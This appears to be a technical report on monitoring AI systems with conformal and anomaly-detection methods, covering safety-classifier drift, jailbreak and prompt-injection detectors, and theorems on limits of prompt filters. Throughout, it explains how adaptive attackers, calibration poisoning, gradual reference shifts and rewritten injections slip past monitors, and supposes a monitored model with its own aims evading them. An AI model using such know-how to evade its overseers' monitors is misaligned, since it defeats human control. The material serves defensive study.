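Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind. The tests covered four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes, with 20 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 800 runs. The table gives the average number of shifted prompts before the alarm.

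| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish (Singapore English) | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimized nonsense suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and the suffixes are strings of characters that an algorithm has tuned to lower a classifier's score. No classifier reacted fastest to every shift. The average delay with the smaller window was 39.7 prompts.

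The monitor passed in 86.8% of the combinations, meaning that it raised its first alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. It eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the shift or on the matching stream. These figures come from a corrected version of the study, in which Leong fixed two errors in the detector code and reran the tests, and the results barely changed.

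The test was easier than it sounds, because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. Even a classifier that recognized the harmful prompts perfectly would have produced a large change in scores. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a fall in accuracy. In the long conversations, the software cut each text after 1,000 characters, so two-thirds of the examples were left with only harmless padding.

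A small test shows what happens when the classifier itself is fooled. Leong collected 22 prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa score them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 attempts, since the scores now looked like those of harmless prompts. (Leong also tried comparing DeBERTa with a second classifier, which is a different kind of check.)

Real traffic is also less uniform than the test streams. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long chats, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The company should therefore calibrate on a sample of its own customers' requests, including unusual ones.

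Sudden and complete shifts are the easiest to detect. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the KS monitor detected 80% of the shifts only when at least 20% of the prompts were of the new kind. A version of CUSUM reached the same detection rate when 4% were new, but took about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because it was almost 100% in one run and 6.6% in another. Leong also ran 50 overlapping martingales, one started at each step. On resampled harmless scores, their false alarm rate was at most 1%, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. For Llama Guard, though, they detected only 13% of the gradual shifts in which a fifth of the prompts changed, while the KS monitor detected 97%.

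### When reweighting fails silently

After an alarm, Leong tried to repair the classifiers' conformal prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels that should contain the correct label 90% of the time. Leong used the same reweighting as WATCH, with a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones.

Reweighting had almost no effect for three of the four safety classifiers. The second classifier had only a few hundred examples, each represented by an embedding of 768 to 4,096 numbers, so it could separate the calibration examples from the new traffic perfectly. It scored every calibration example as unlike the new traffic, so they all got the minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no weighting. For ShieldGemma, the prediction sets contained the correct label for 19% of the paraphrased prompts before reweighting and 19.5% afterwards.

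An operator could easily overlook this. A common check on reweighting is the effective sample size, which is low when a few examples have most of the weight. Here all the weights were equal, so it was 300 out of 300, which looks like a perfect result.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made perfect separation impossible, which made the weights useful again. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again. Leong did not measure coverage after compression for the other shifts. Even perfect weights, which can correct for a different mix of inputs, would not have guaranteed 90% coverage, because the new prompts all counted as harmful and the calibration set had no harmful examples to weight.

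### Recognizing a new kind of attack

A company that receives many jailbreak attempts may want to know whether they come from methods it has already prepared for. An attacker who switches between two known methods changes the traffic but doesn't call for a new defence. The detector that Qian and colleagues built for this purpose, Persist-3, works as follows:

1. For each known attack method, collect the internal representations that its prompts produce in the target model, and compress them to at most 32 numbers.
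2. When a new prompt arrives, measure its distance from each known method and turn the distance into a conformal p-value. There is one p-value per method.
3. For each method, average −ln p over the last ten prompts. The average is high if the method explains those prompts badly.
4. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the best-fitting method. Raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

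For prompts from a known method, the average of −ln p is about 1. The main test used a threshold of 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08 under every known method. Each alarm depends only on the last 12 prompts, so after a switch between known methods, the old method stops affecting the alarm once 12 new prompts have arrived.

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four language models, and treated each method in turn as unknown. They tested streams of 1,000 prompts that switched methods halfway. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches to an unknown method, and another detector, SR-DKW, detected 64.8%. SR-DKW uses more cautious versions of the same p-values and adds up the evidence over the whole stream with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Neither raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams from a single known method, and both reacted to fewer than 1% of switches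 between known methods. When Qian and colleagues restricted SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, so its advantage came from using evidence from further back in the stream.

A long memory leads to more false alarms when the calibration streams are short. With thresholds chosen on streams of 40 prompts, SR-DKW's false alarm rate rose to 14.8% on streams of 1,000, while Persist-3's reached 1%.

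The detection rate depended almost entirely on how much the unknown method differed from its closest known relative (the correlation was 0.98 across the eleven methods). If a new method produces the same p-values as an old one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart. Alternating methods also helped the attacker. When three prompts from an unknown method alternated with three from a known one, Persist-3 detected only 8% of the unknown stretches, although it raised at least one such alarm in 61% of the streams.

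Either detector can supplement an existing guardrail that checks prompts one at a time. After an alarm, every later prompt in the stream gets a stricter review. Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Llama 2, an older model from Meta.

| Guardrail | Attacks blocked alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

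The gain was 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points, assuming the stricter review stops every attack sent to it. The detectors sent an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts to review, and each 100 extra reviews stopped five to eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The streams contained only attack prompts. In ordinary traffic, a customer's question about shoes would also fail to match any known attack, so a company would first have to separate suspected attacks from everything else.

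### Intervals that update themselves

An operator can let the intervals adjust as the traffic changes instead of raising an alarm. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) introduced EnbPI for data such as solar and wind power, where the weather and the seasons make exchangeability unrealistic. EnbPI trains many models, each on a random sample of the past. For every past observation, it averages the predictions of the models that did not train on that observation and records the error. The interval for the next value is the new prediction plus a range of recent errors. As the true values arrive, their errors replace the oldest ones, without retraining the models.

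EnbPI allows the data to drift, but it relies on assumptions about the errors. In the simplest version of the theory, coverage approaches the target if recent errors are independent and have the same distribution, and if the models become accurate as the amount of data grows.

Xu and Xie suggest anomaly detection as one use of their method, but a monitor that sets its limit from recent errors can quickly stop detecting a fault. Suppose the company keeps its latest 999 errors and sets the limit at the tenth largest, as in its original monitor. A bug then makes some replies 300 tokens too long, more than any normal error. The first ten faulty replies set off the alarm. Their errors are now the ten largest in the list, so the limit rises to 300 tokens and the next faulty reply doesn't set off the alarm.

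Adaptive conformal inference, the rule that adjusted the simulated racing car's safety margin, goes further by correcting the alarm rate directly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) tested the rule on daily swings in stock prices with a target of 90% coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed conformal intervals failed badly for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, while the adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90%. A larger step size, γ, makes the rule react faster but makes interval widths less stable.

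The rule needs no assumption about the data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes its guarantee as weaker than the usual one, since coverage is correct only on average over the stream. This is often a good trade-off for someone who wants useful forecasts when conditions change.

### Why a guaranteed alarm rate carries no information

The same guarantee defeats a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a value falls outside its interval. Write a₁ for the working alarm level at the start and a for the level after T observations. Every observation adds γα to the level and every alarm subtracts γ, so

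a = a₁ + γ(αT − number of alarms),

and therefore

number of alarms = αT + (a₁ − a)/γ.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the last term in the formula is bounded, whatever the data. If the level drops below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so there are no alarms and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty, so every value raises an alarm and the level falls.

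Suppose the company applies the rule to its 100,000 daily replies, with α and the starting level both at 1% and γ at 0.005. The term (a₁ − a)/γ then lies between −199 and 3, so the rule raises between 801 and 1,003 alarms on the first day, whether the assistant works perfectly or a bug makes every reply ten times too long.

In the second case, the first three faulty replies might set off three alarms. The working level would then be just below 0, making the interval infinite, so the next 97 or so replies could not raise an alarm, whatever they contained. If the assistant instead became perfectly predictable, the interval would shrink until trivial differences set off the alarm.

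The argument applies to any rule that drives the long-run share of alarms to α on every possible sequence. The share is then the same for a sequence of only normal observations as for a sequence of only anomalies, so it can't be used to tell them apart. On the sequence of anomalies, the monitor catches a share α of them, like the monitor that used a random number as its score, so it misses 99% when α is 1%.

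The change still shows in the working level and in the width of the intervals, and an operator can plot either one. Burger treats a sudden widening of the interval as a warning in itself. The racing-car monitor also avoids the problem, because it raised an alarm when the predicted safety margin fell below zero rather than when a prediction was wrong.

Another solution is to keep the reference fixed, as Leong did in the main tests. A fault cannot become part of a fixed reference, but the reference gradually goes out of date, and harmless changes then cause more and more false alarms. For long deployments with harmless drift, Leong recommends a rolling reference. However, this also lets anyone who can influence the traffic shift it in steps too small to notice.

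## Why are deliberately crafted deviations harder to catch than random ones?

A false negative rate is an average over one collection of anomalies. If a monitor raises an alarm when a score s(x) exceeds a limit q, its false negative rate estimates

average miss rate = P(s(x) ≤ q), for an anomaly x drawn at random from that collection.

An adaptive attacker, someone who takes the monitor into account when crafting a deviation, does not draw at random. Let H be the set of all outputs that would do the intended harm and that the attacker can bring about. The attacker needs only one member of H with a score within the limit, so

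worst-case miss rate = 1 if any x in H has s(x) ≤ q, and 0 otherwise.

A monitor's average miss rate can be close to 0% while its worst-case miss rate is 100%. Suppose a bug makes the customer-service assistant paste whole pages from other customers' files into its replies, and 95% of these replies are long enough to fall outside their intervals. The length monitor then misses 5% of them. An attacker who wants a single home address needs only a few dozen extra tokens. For the question about returning shoes, the interval runs from 240 to 600 tokens, so a 500-token reply containing the address never raises an alarm, and the miss rate for this attacker is 100%.

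More data would not help, because the 500-token reply would stay inside the interval even if the company knew the limit and the 5% exactly. The coverage guarantee gives no protection either. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) points out that the guarantee lapses during an attack, because tampered data are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports an extreme case with altered images. A distance-based detector calibrated to a 5% false positive rate caught every image whose maker had ignored it and none whose maker had taken it into account.

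### Who the attacker can be

The adversary can be a user, who writes the requests, sees the replies and can try again. It can also be a third party, who plants instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will later read, and who may never see the result. The monitored model itself can be the adversary if training has given it aims that its operator doesn't share, and in that case it produces the outputs that the monitor scores.

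A monitor may be secure against one of these adversaries and vulnerable to another. In the system that Arunkumar and colleagues studied, a language model manages industrial maintenance by reading sensor data, looking up procedures in manuals and issuing work orders. A separate neural network predicts how many more operating cycles each machine will last, and conformal calibration puts an interval around the prediction. An adversary who tampers with the sensor readings can move this interval, but one who plants text in a manual cannot, because the network does not take the manuals as input.

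### Harm that the score does not register

Planted text can cause harm without changing the prediction interval. In an example from Arunkumar and colleagues, the network predicts that a machine has 70 cycles left, with an interval from 42.1 to 97.9. The right decision is a routine inspection. A fake service bulletin causes the language model to order immediate maintenance instead, but the work order accurately reports the predicted 70 cycles. A monitor that checks whether the reported number lies inside the interval doesn't detect the error.

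The monitor built by Arunkumar and colleagues derives the appropriate urgency from the prediction interval and compares it with the work order. This catches a false bulletin that changes the urgency, but an attacker could leave the urgency alone and change the part number, the technician's qualifications or the date, which the monitor doesn't check. Arunkumar and colleagues accept this because they estimate that such errors cost $100 to $2,000, compared with $50,000 for a missed failure.

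A score can also miss tampering in one direction. An early version of the monitor raised an alarm when the interval extended too far below zero, since a machine cannot have negative remaining life. That rule can catch tampering that makes a healthy machine look worn out. Mistaking a failing machine for a healthy one is more expensive, but the rule never catches tampering that causes this mistake, because such tampering moves the interval up, away from zero.

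Qian and colleagues prove that their jailbreak detectors cannot recognize a new attack method if its p-values have the same distribution as those of a known method. A longer memory or a better way of combining the p-values would not help, because the p-values do not contain the information needed to tell the two methods apart. That information can be lost when the detectors compress a prompt's internal representation, if the difference between the methods lies entirely in the discarded part. The p-values remain valid for prompts from known methods, so checking the false alarm rate would not reveal the problem.

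### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, and one success is enough to steal a single secret. If a monitor misses each attempt with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 92% for 50 attempts.

However, about 47 of those 50 attempts would also raise an alarm. If the company blocks an account at its first alarm, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has a 5% chance. But with a 1% false alarm rate, this policy would also block about 39% of honest customers who send 50 requests. Blocking at the third alarm would affect only 1.4% of these customers, but would give the attacker a 14% chance of success. These figures assume that alarms are independent and that the attacker cannot open another account.

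Attempts are rarely independent in practice. Most monitors give the same score to the same text every time, so repeating a request that raised an alarm won't get it through, but one that got through will keep getting through until somebody changes the monitor or the model. An average miss rate of 5% may therefore mean that the monitor misses the same 5% of requests every time.

Attackers may also be able to practise in private, where failures raise no alarms. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, images made to evade one detector were just as good at evading a second one fitted to different data. The attacker needed to know the type of detector but not its settings.

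Many attempts also give the defender more evidence. Qian and colleagues prove that if a new method's prompts fit every known method badly enough, the chance that their Persist-3 detector raises no alarm over m blocks of 12 prompts is at most qᵐ, where q is below 1 and depends on how badly the prompts fit. If q were 0.5, the attacker would have at most about a 3% chance of sending 60 prompts, or five blocks, without an alarm. The theorem gives no such bound for a method that closely resembles a known one.

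### Changing what counts as normal

A monitor's limit is calculated from data on normal behavior, so anyone who can influence that data can influence the limit. Suppose the company collects its 999 calibration replies from live traffic, and someone has caused ten of them to miss their predicted length by at least 400 tokens. The limit is the 990th smallest error, which is now the smallest of those ten, so it rises from 180 tokens to at least 400. With only nine such replies, the limit could not exceed the largest error among the other replies.

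Lowering the alarm level α reduces the number of bad examples needed to control the limit. Out of 999 examples, ten are enough at α = 1%, whereas it would take 100 at α = 10%. An operator who lowers α to reduce false alarms therefore also makes the limit easier to manipulate.

Some monitors update their reference as they run, so an attacker can shift it gradually. The maintenance monitor compares each new prediction with the last few it accepted for the same machine, allowing for the cycles that have passed since. It leaves out rejected predictions, so an attack that raises an alarm cannot distort the reference. But if an attack alters a prediction too slightly to raise an alarm, that prediction becomes part of the reference for the next one.

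Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines, using a version of the monitor that remembers the last five accepted predictions. When the monitor was set to refer at most 5% of normal cases to a person, a prediction could differ from the reference by about 18 cycles without being referred. Raising the setting to 20% reduced this to about 11 cycles, but increased the actual share of normal cases referred from 3% to 16.5%. By their measure, a patient attacker could still make a healthy engine appear to need maintenance 78% of the time, down from 87%, because the attacker can make up for smaller steps by taking more of them.

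### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, for one well-studied kind of attack, detecting crafted inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection seems easier because a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong.

The attacks are small changes to an input, such as a photograph, that make a classifier give the wrong label. The attacker can alter the picture by at most a distance ε (epsilon), under a fixed distance measure. A plain classifier is robust on a picture if it labels every version within that distance correctly. A classifier with a detector can also reject pictures, so it is robust if it labels the original correctly and either rejects each altered version or labels it correctly. Tramèr's error rate takes the worst altered version of each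 picture and averages over pictures.

Given a detector that is robust up to distance ε, Tramèr constructs a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and has no higher error rate:

1. Run the detector on the picture. If it accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within a distance of ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a picture by at most ε/2. The search will find something, because the original is within the search area and the detector accepts it. Anything the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered picture, and therefore at most ε from the original. The detector is robust up to that distance, so whatever it accepts there has the correct label. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

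The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust up to ε if it rejects every picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If an altered picture passes this test, the point halfway between it and the original must have the same label as both, so the altered picture is labelled correctly.

The search in the second step would take far too long with a real neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier or show that good detectors are impossible. Some hardness results for robust classification also don't carry over to detection. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a very robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A good detector for that task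 would imply only a slow robust classifier, which the result already allows.

Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seemed to be short of data rather than computing power, so a claim of robust detection at distance ε deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. One claimed 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 to small photographs, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best classifier then known achieved 30% against changes of that smaller size. Most of the 14 studies tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks but treated the result as if it covered every attack.

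The theorem applies to any detector, including one with a conformal limit, but it assumes a bound, ε, on how far the attacker can move the input. A customer can type anything, so the company has no natural value for ε. The theorem also concerns tasks with one correct label. For text generation, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a later proof that detecting adversarial inputs can be strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's answers.

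### A theorem about prompt filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied attacks on language models without any limit on distance. They asked whether a filter that is much cheaper to run than the model can always recognize prompts that lead to harmful answers. Their proof that it cannot rests on three assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals when it checks a prompt.
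- Harmless prompts are very varied, and the filter has to let most of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation, which cannot be sped up by using more computers, although its maker can create it quickly.

The theorem shows that for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is some language model and some source of adversarial prompts that can cause it to give harmful answers, yet no filter of this kind can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones. Writing a prompt involves many random choices of words. An attacker can replace those choices with a puzzle that looks random, so the prompt reads like any other but carries a hidden instruction. The model in the proof can solve the puzzle because it has more computing time than the filter.

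Every score that such a filter could compute has practically the same distribution for harmless and adversarial prompts. The result is therefore a computational version of the limit that Qian and colleagues proved, because the prompt contains the information needed to tell the two apart but the filter lacks the computing power to extract it.

How much less computation the filter must use than the model depends on the puzzle. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model takes t steps and the filter takes t^ε, where ε is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the model takes a trillion steps and ε is 0.5, the filter takes a million. If ε is 0.9, the filter takes about a sixteenth as many steps as the model. Real filters tend to be much smaller than the models they guard. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), which contains the later version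 of the theorem, gives the example of Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters. But that doesn't establish that the gap in any particular product is large enough for the theorem to apply.

The theorem also proves only that a vulnerable model exists. That model contains a special routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that it may be contrived, but they argue that an outsider who cannot inspect a model cannot rule out such a routine, and that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is broader than the result. A filter that uses little compute could still work well on a particular model, and the theorem does not cover filters that are as powerful as the model or can examine its internals.

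A companion theorem treats the model as the adversary and shows that its harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from a safe model's outputs, even for a filter that runs longer than the model does. This requires harm that is itself very hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. A leaked address is easier to recognize, because the company that deployed the model could compare each reply with its customer records.

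Later work is more favourable to defenders. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every classification task that can be learned efficiently enough has a defence that withstands all sufficiently weaker attackers, a single attack that beats all sufficiently weaker defenders, or both. "Sufficiently weaker" means limited to less than about the square root of the other side's computing resources. They also construct a task that involves generating answers and has neither. In that task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can succeed where every fixed model fails.

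### What limits an attacker

The worst-case miss rate is 1 only if some harmful output can pass as normal, and some kinds of harm require an output that can't. For example, if an attacker wants the assistant to produce a single 10,000-token reply, any output that achieves this is far outside the interval. The length monitor would catch it even if the attacker knew exactly how the monitor works.

*Trinetra.Q* (2026) studies attacks on quantum computers, which constantly correct their own errors. Tampering with these corrections can spoil a calculation. The study gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of the monitor and tried 60 strategies. None made the results less reliable while keeping every monitored statistic within its normal range, because adjusting one statistic to look normal disturbed another. This is good evidence that a monitor is harder to evade when it checks several related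 statistics instead of one, although an untested strategy might still succeed.

*Trinetra.Q* also argues that an attacker who wants to evade a second detector is confined to 1.7% of the inputs that cause errors. This is more reassuring about random faults than about attacks, because an attacker who can choose the input freely may need only one from that 1.7%.

Attackers may also lack information. A third detector in the study uses canaries, test items mixed in with the real work to reveal any tampering with them. The attacker can evade it only by recognizing the canaries and leaving them alone. Detection remained strong when the attacker recognized them with up to about 90% accuracy, and failed only as accuracy approached 99%. Even an attacker who knows how the monitor works may be unable to find an input that evades it, because the search may take too long. *A cryptographic approach to black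 box adversarial machine learning* (2019) bases its security guarantee on the difficulty of finding such inputs, even though they may exist.

Evading the monitor can also make an attack less useful. If a normal answer about returning shoes needs 200 tokens, a reply within the 600-token limit can hold at most 400 tokens of stolen data. Stealing 20,000 tokens would take at least 50 such replies, each of which another monitor might catch. Arunkumar and colleagues prove a similar bound for sensor tampering. A single change that raises no alarm can shift the predicted life by at most the alarm threshold plus the distance between the untampered prediction and the nearest limit it must not cross.

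*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a game. In one example, an attacker wants to upload a 100 MB file from someone else's computer as fast as possible, and a monitor checks the total uploaded each hour. The owner rarely uploads much, so a fast upload would stand out. If the attacker could upload only 5 MB an hour unnoticed, the theft would take 20 hours.

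In the game, an action x is worth R(x) to the attacker if it goes undetected and nothing otherwise. If the monitor detects it with probability ρ(x), the attacker chooses the action with the highest expected payoff,

(1 − ρ(x)) × R(x).

Petrova and colleagues tested this on the theft of data through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The attacker's payoff approximated the amount of data stolen. They compared four standard anomaly detectors with one they trained to minimize the attacker's best payoff, all with a target false positive rate of 5%. The table shows the attacker's best action against each detector. The chance of escaping detection can be calculated from the two payoffs.

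| Detector | Payoff if undetected | Chance of escaping detection | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the attacker's goals | 147 | 40% | 59 |
| Principal component analysis | 167 | 51% | 86 |
| Isolation forest | 218 | 40% | 87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 188 | 46% | 87 |
| Cluster-based | 232 | 57% | 131 |

The attacker's best action carried a 43% to 60% risk of detection, because a smaller theft would have been safer but worth less. The isolation forest and the specially trained detector missed the attacker's best action equally often, but the attacker could take about 50% more against the isolation forest, a difference the miss rate alone would not show. Petrova and colleagues estimated the best actions by trying 30,000 possibilities for each detector, so a more thorough attacker might do somewhat better against any of them.

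## How much detection is lost when inputs are crafted?

An attacker who takes a monitor into account may get past it every time or never, depending on what the score measures, so the loss of detection has to be tested for each monitor. Biswas (2026) measured this loss for prompt-injection detectors in *Confidently Wrong*. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that an AI system reads, meant to divert the system from its task. For example, a customer could send a customer-service assistant an invoice with a hidden instruction to approve a refund. To catch such attacks, an operator can have a small model read each text first and score how likely it is to be an attack, from 0 to 1.

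The study covers three detectors that anyone can download: ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's limit at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts, which is nearly the same as conformal calibration with α at 1%. Biswas then kept the limits fixed while the detectors scored other collections of text.

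Biswas counts five "shifts", but one is the collection that supplied the calibration prompts, and another contains no attacks. The other three are new kinds of attack: jailbreaks and two kinds of instructions inserted into documents. The first kind of instruction adds harmful content, such as a scam. The second, called a hijack, adds nothing harmful but changes what the system does, for example by making it answer in emoji or in another language.

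| Test collection | Attacks | Missed, ProtectAI-v2 | Missed, Prompt Guard 86M | Missed, Prompt Guard 22M | False alarms, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (calibration source) | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 1.0%, 1.0%, 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 1.3%, 16.6%, 19.6% |
| Harmful content in documents | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 39.7%, 14.5%, 2.7% |
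| Hijacks in documents | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 39.7%, 14.5%, 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 0 | – | – | – | 46.0%, 19.2%, 13.0% |

The false negative rate ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble what they were built to catch. However, both sizes of Prompt Guard also flagged at least one in six of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak collection.

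Even on the calibration source, where nothing had changed, the detectors missed 53% to 84% of the attacks, although calibration held false alarms to 1% as intended. Switching to hijacks raised the miss rates by only 13 to 16 percentage points.

That comparison understates the loss, because the false alarm rates changed as well. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 31% of the documents with hijacks but 40% of the harmless ones, so an alarm was evidence against an attack. Biswas also used harmless documents to reset the limits and bring false alarms back to 1%. ProtectAI-v2 then caught one of the 150 hijacks, compared with 45% of the direct injections at the same false alarm rate. The larger Prompt Guard caught six hijacks, compared with 47% of the direct injections, and the smaller one caught none, compared with 16%.

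The test's 150 hijacks cover only five types, with 30 examples of each, so they are weak evidence about other types. The documents were also very short, with a median length of 19 tokens including the attack, and the instruction always came at the end.

### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Biswas also measured how low the missed attacks scored, using "severity", which is one minus their average score. A severity of 1 means every missed attack scored zero. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, whether the detector missed 8% of the attacks or 97%.

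The low limits explain part of this. They were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the limit, so the severity for the larger Prompt Guard had to be above 0.996. Biswas therefore checked whether the missed attacks scored just under the limits and found that they did not. Their average scores were roughly 0.001 to 0.007, between one-thirtieth and half of the limit.

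Severity does not affect the alarms because, as with the toxicity scores described earlier, rescaling every score leaves the alarms unchanged. For example, taking fourth roots would turn 0.0016 into 0.2 and lower the severity to about 0.8. But the low scores matter to anyone who reads them as probabilities. If an operator sent a text to a human reviewer only when its score was between 0.1 and 0.9, treating these as the doubtful cases, none of the missed attacks would have reached the reviewer.

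### Why the usual calibration check looked good

The expected calibration error is a standard check on whether scores work as probabilities. It sorts all texts into groups with similar scores, compares each group's average score with its share of attacks, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Biswas calls this the pooled error because it mixes attacks with harmless texts.

For the larger Prompt Guard on harmful content in documents, the pooled error was only 0.062, but the error on the attacks alone was 0.907.

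The pooled error is low because attacks were rare. Suppose a detector scores m attacks close to zero. Each attack is one of N texts, and its gap can't be larger than 1, so together they add at most m/N to the pooled error. With 60 attacks, that limit is 0.072 among 838 texts and 0.0006 among 100,000. Adding harmless texts lowers the pooled error without changing the error on attacks alone.

The pooled error means little here, because a detector that gave every text a score of zero, and so caught no attacks, would do almost as well as Prompt Guard. Its pooled error would be the share of attacks, 0.072, compared with Prompt Guard's 0.062. On hijacks, it would be 0.162, compared with 0.159 for both sizes of Prompt Guard.

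Every attack has a true label of 1, so the error on attacks alone is one minus their average score, and 0.907 means that they scored 0.093 on average. Attacks can score this low even when the probabilities are calibrated. For example, a detector that gave all 838 texts a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but its error on attacks alone would be 0.928.

It also doesn't show that the monitor missed them. With its limit set at 0.004, the larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of these 60 attacks but also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

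### New kinds of attack and attacks rewritten to pass

Nobody had adapted the attacks in the table to these three detectors. Many of the hijacks got through because their wording sounded harmless. In a follow-up experiment, ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside documents. Length did not explain the drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless filler. Both sizes of Prompt Guard gave the instructions low scores with or without a document.

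Unlike the other three detectors, a fourth failed because its limit was too high. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. With a limit frozen in the same way, it missed 80.5% of the hijacks. The area under its ROC curve was 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.62 for the other three, so it usually scored a hijack above a harmless document. But it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, well below the allowed 1%. Recalibrating on documents made the other detectors miss more hijacks, but it would lower this detector's limit and catch more.

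A missed attack does harm only if it succeeds. Biswas ran the 210 document attacks on two small Qwen2.5 models that had no other protection, and about two in five succeeded. Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. Of the successful attacks, ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard missed 53% to 68%, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed at least 97%.

Biswas then measured how many attacks detectors miss when an attacker adapts, using versions of 91 attacks rewritten to get past a particular detector. The larger Prompt Guard missed 54 of the originals and 90 of the rewritten versions. ProtectAI-v2's misses rose from 59 to 79.

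The rewriting also weakened the attacks. On the smaller Qwen model, 35 of the 91 originals worked. Of the rewritten versions, 14 got past Prompt Guard and worked, and 15 got past ProtectAI-v2 and worked. If missed originals worked as often as caught ones, as in the larger test, the corresponding numbers for the originals would be about 21 for Prompt Guard and 23 for ProtectAI-v2. An attacker would therefore have done better on average with the originals, even though the detectors missed far more of the rewritten versions. But Biswas selected the rewritten versions only for their low scores, not for whether they still worked. An attacker who selected for both, or who could also try the original, would succeed more often.

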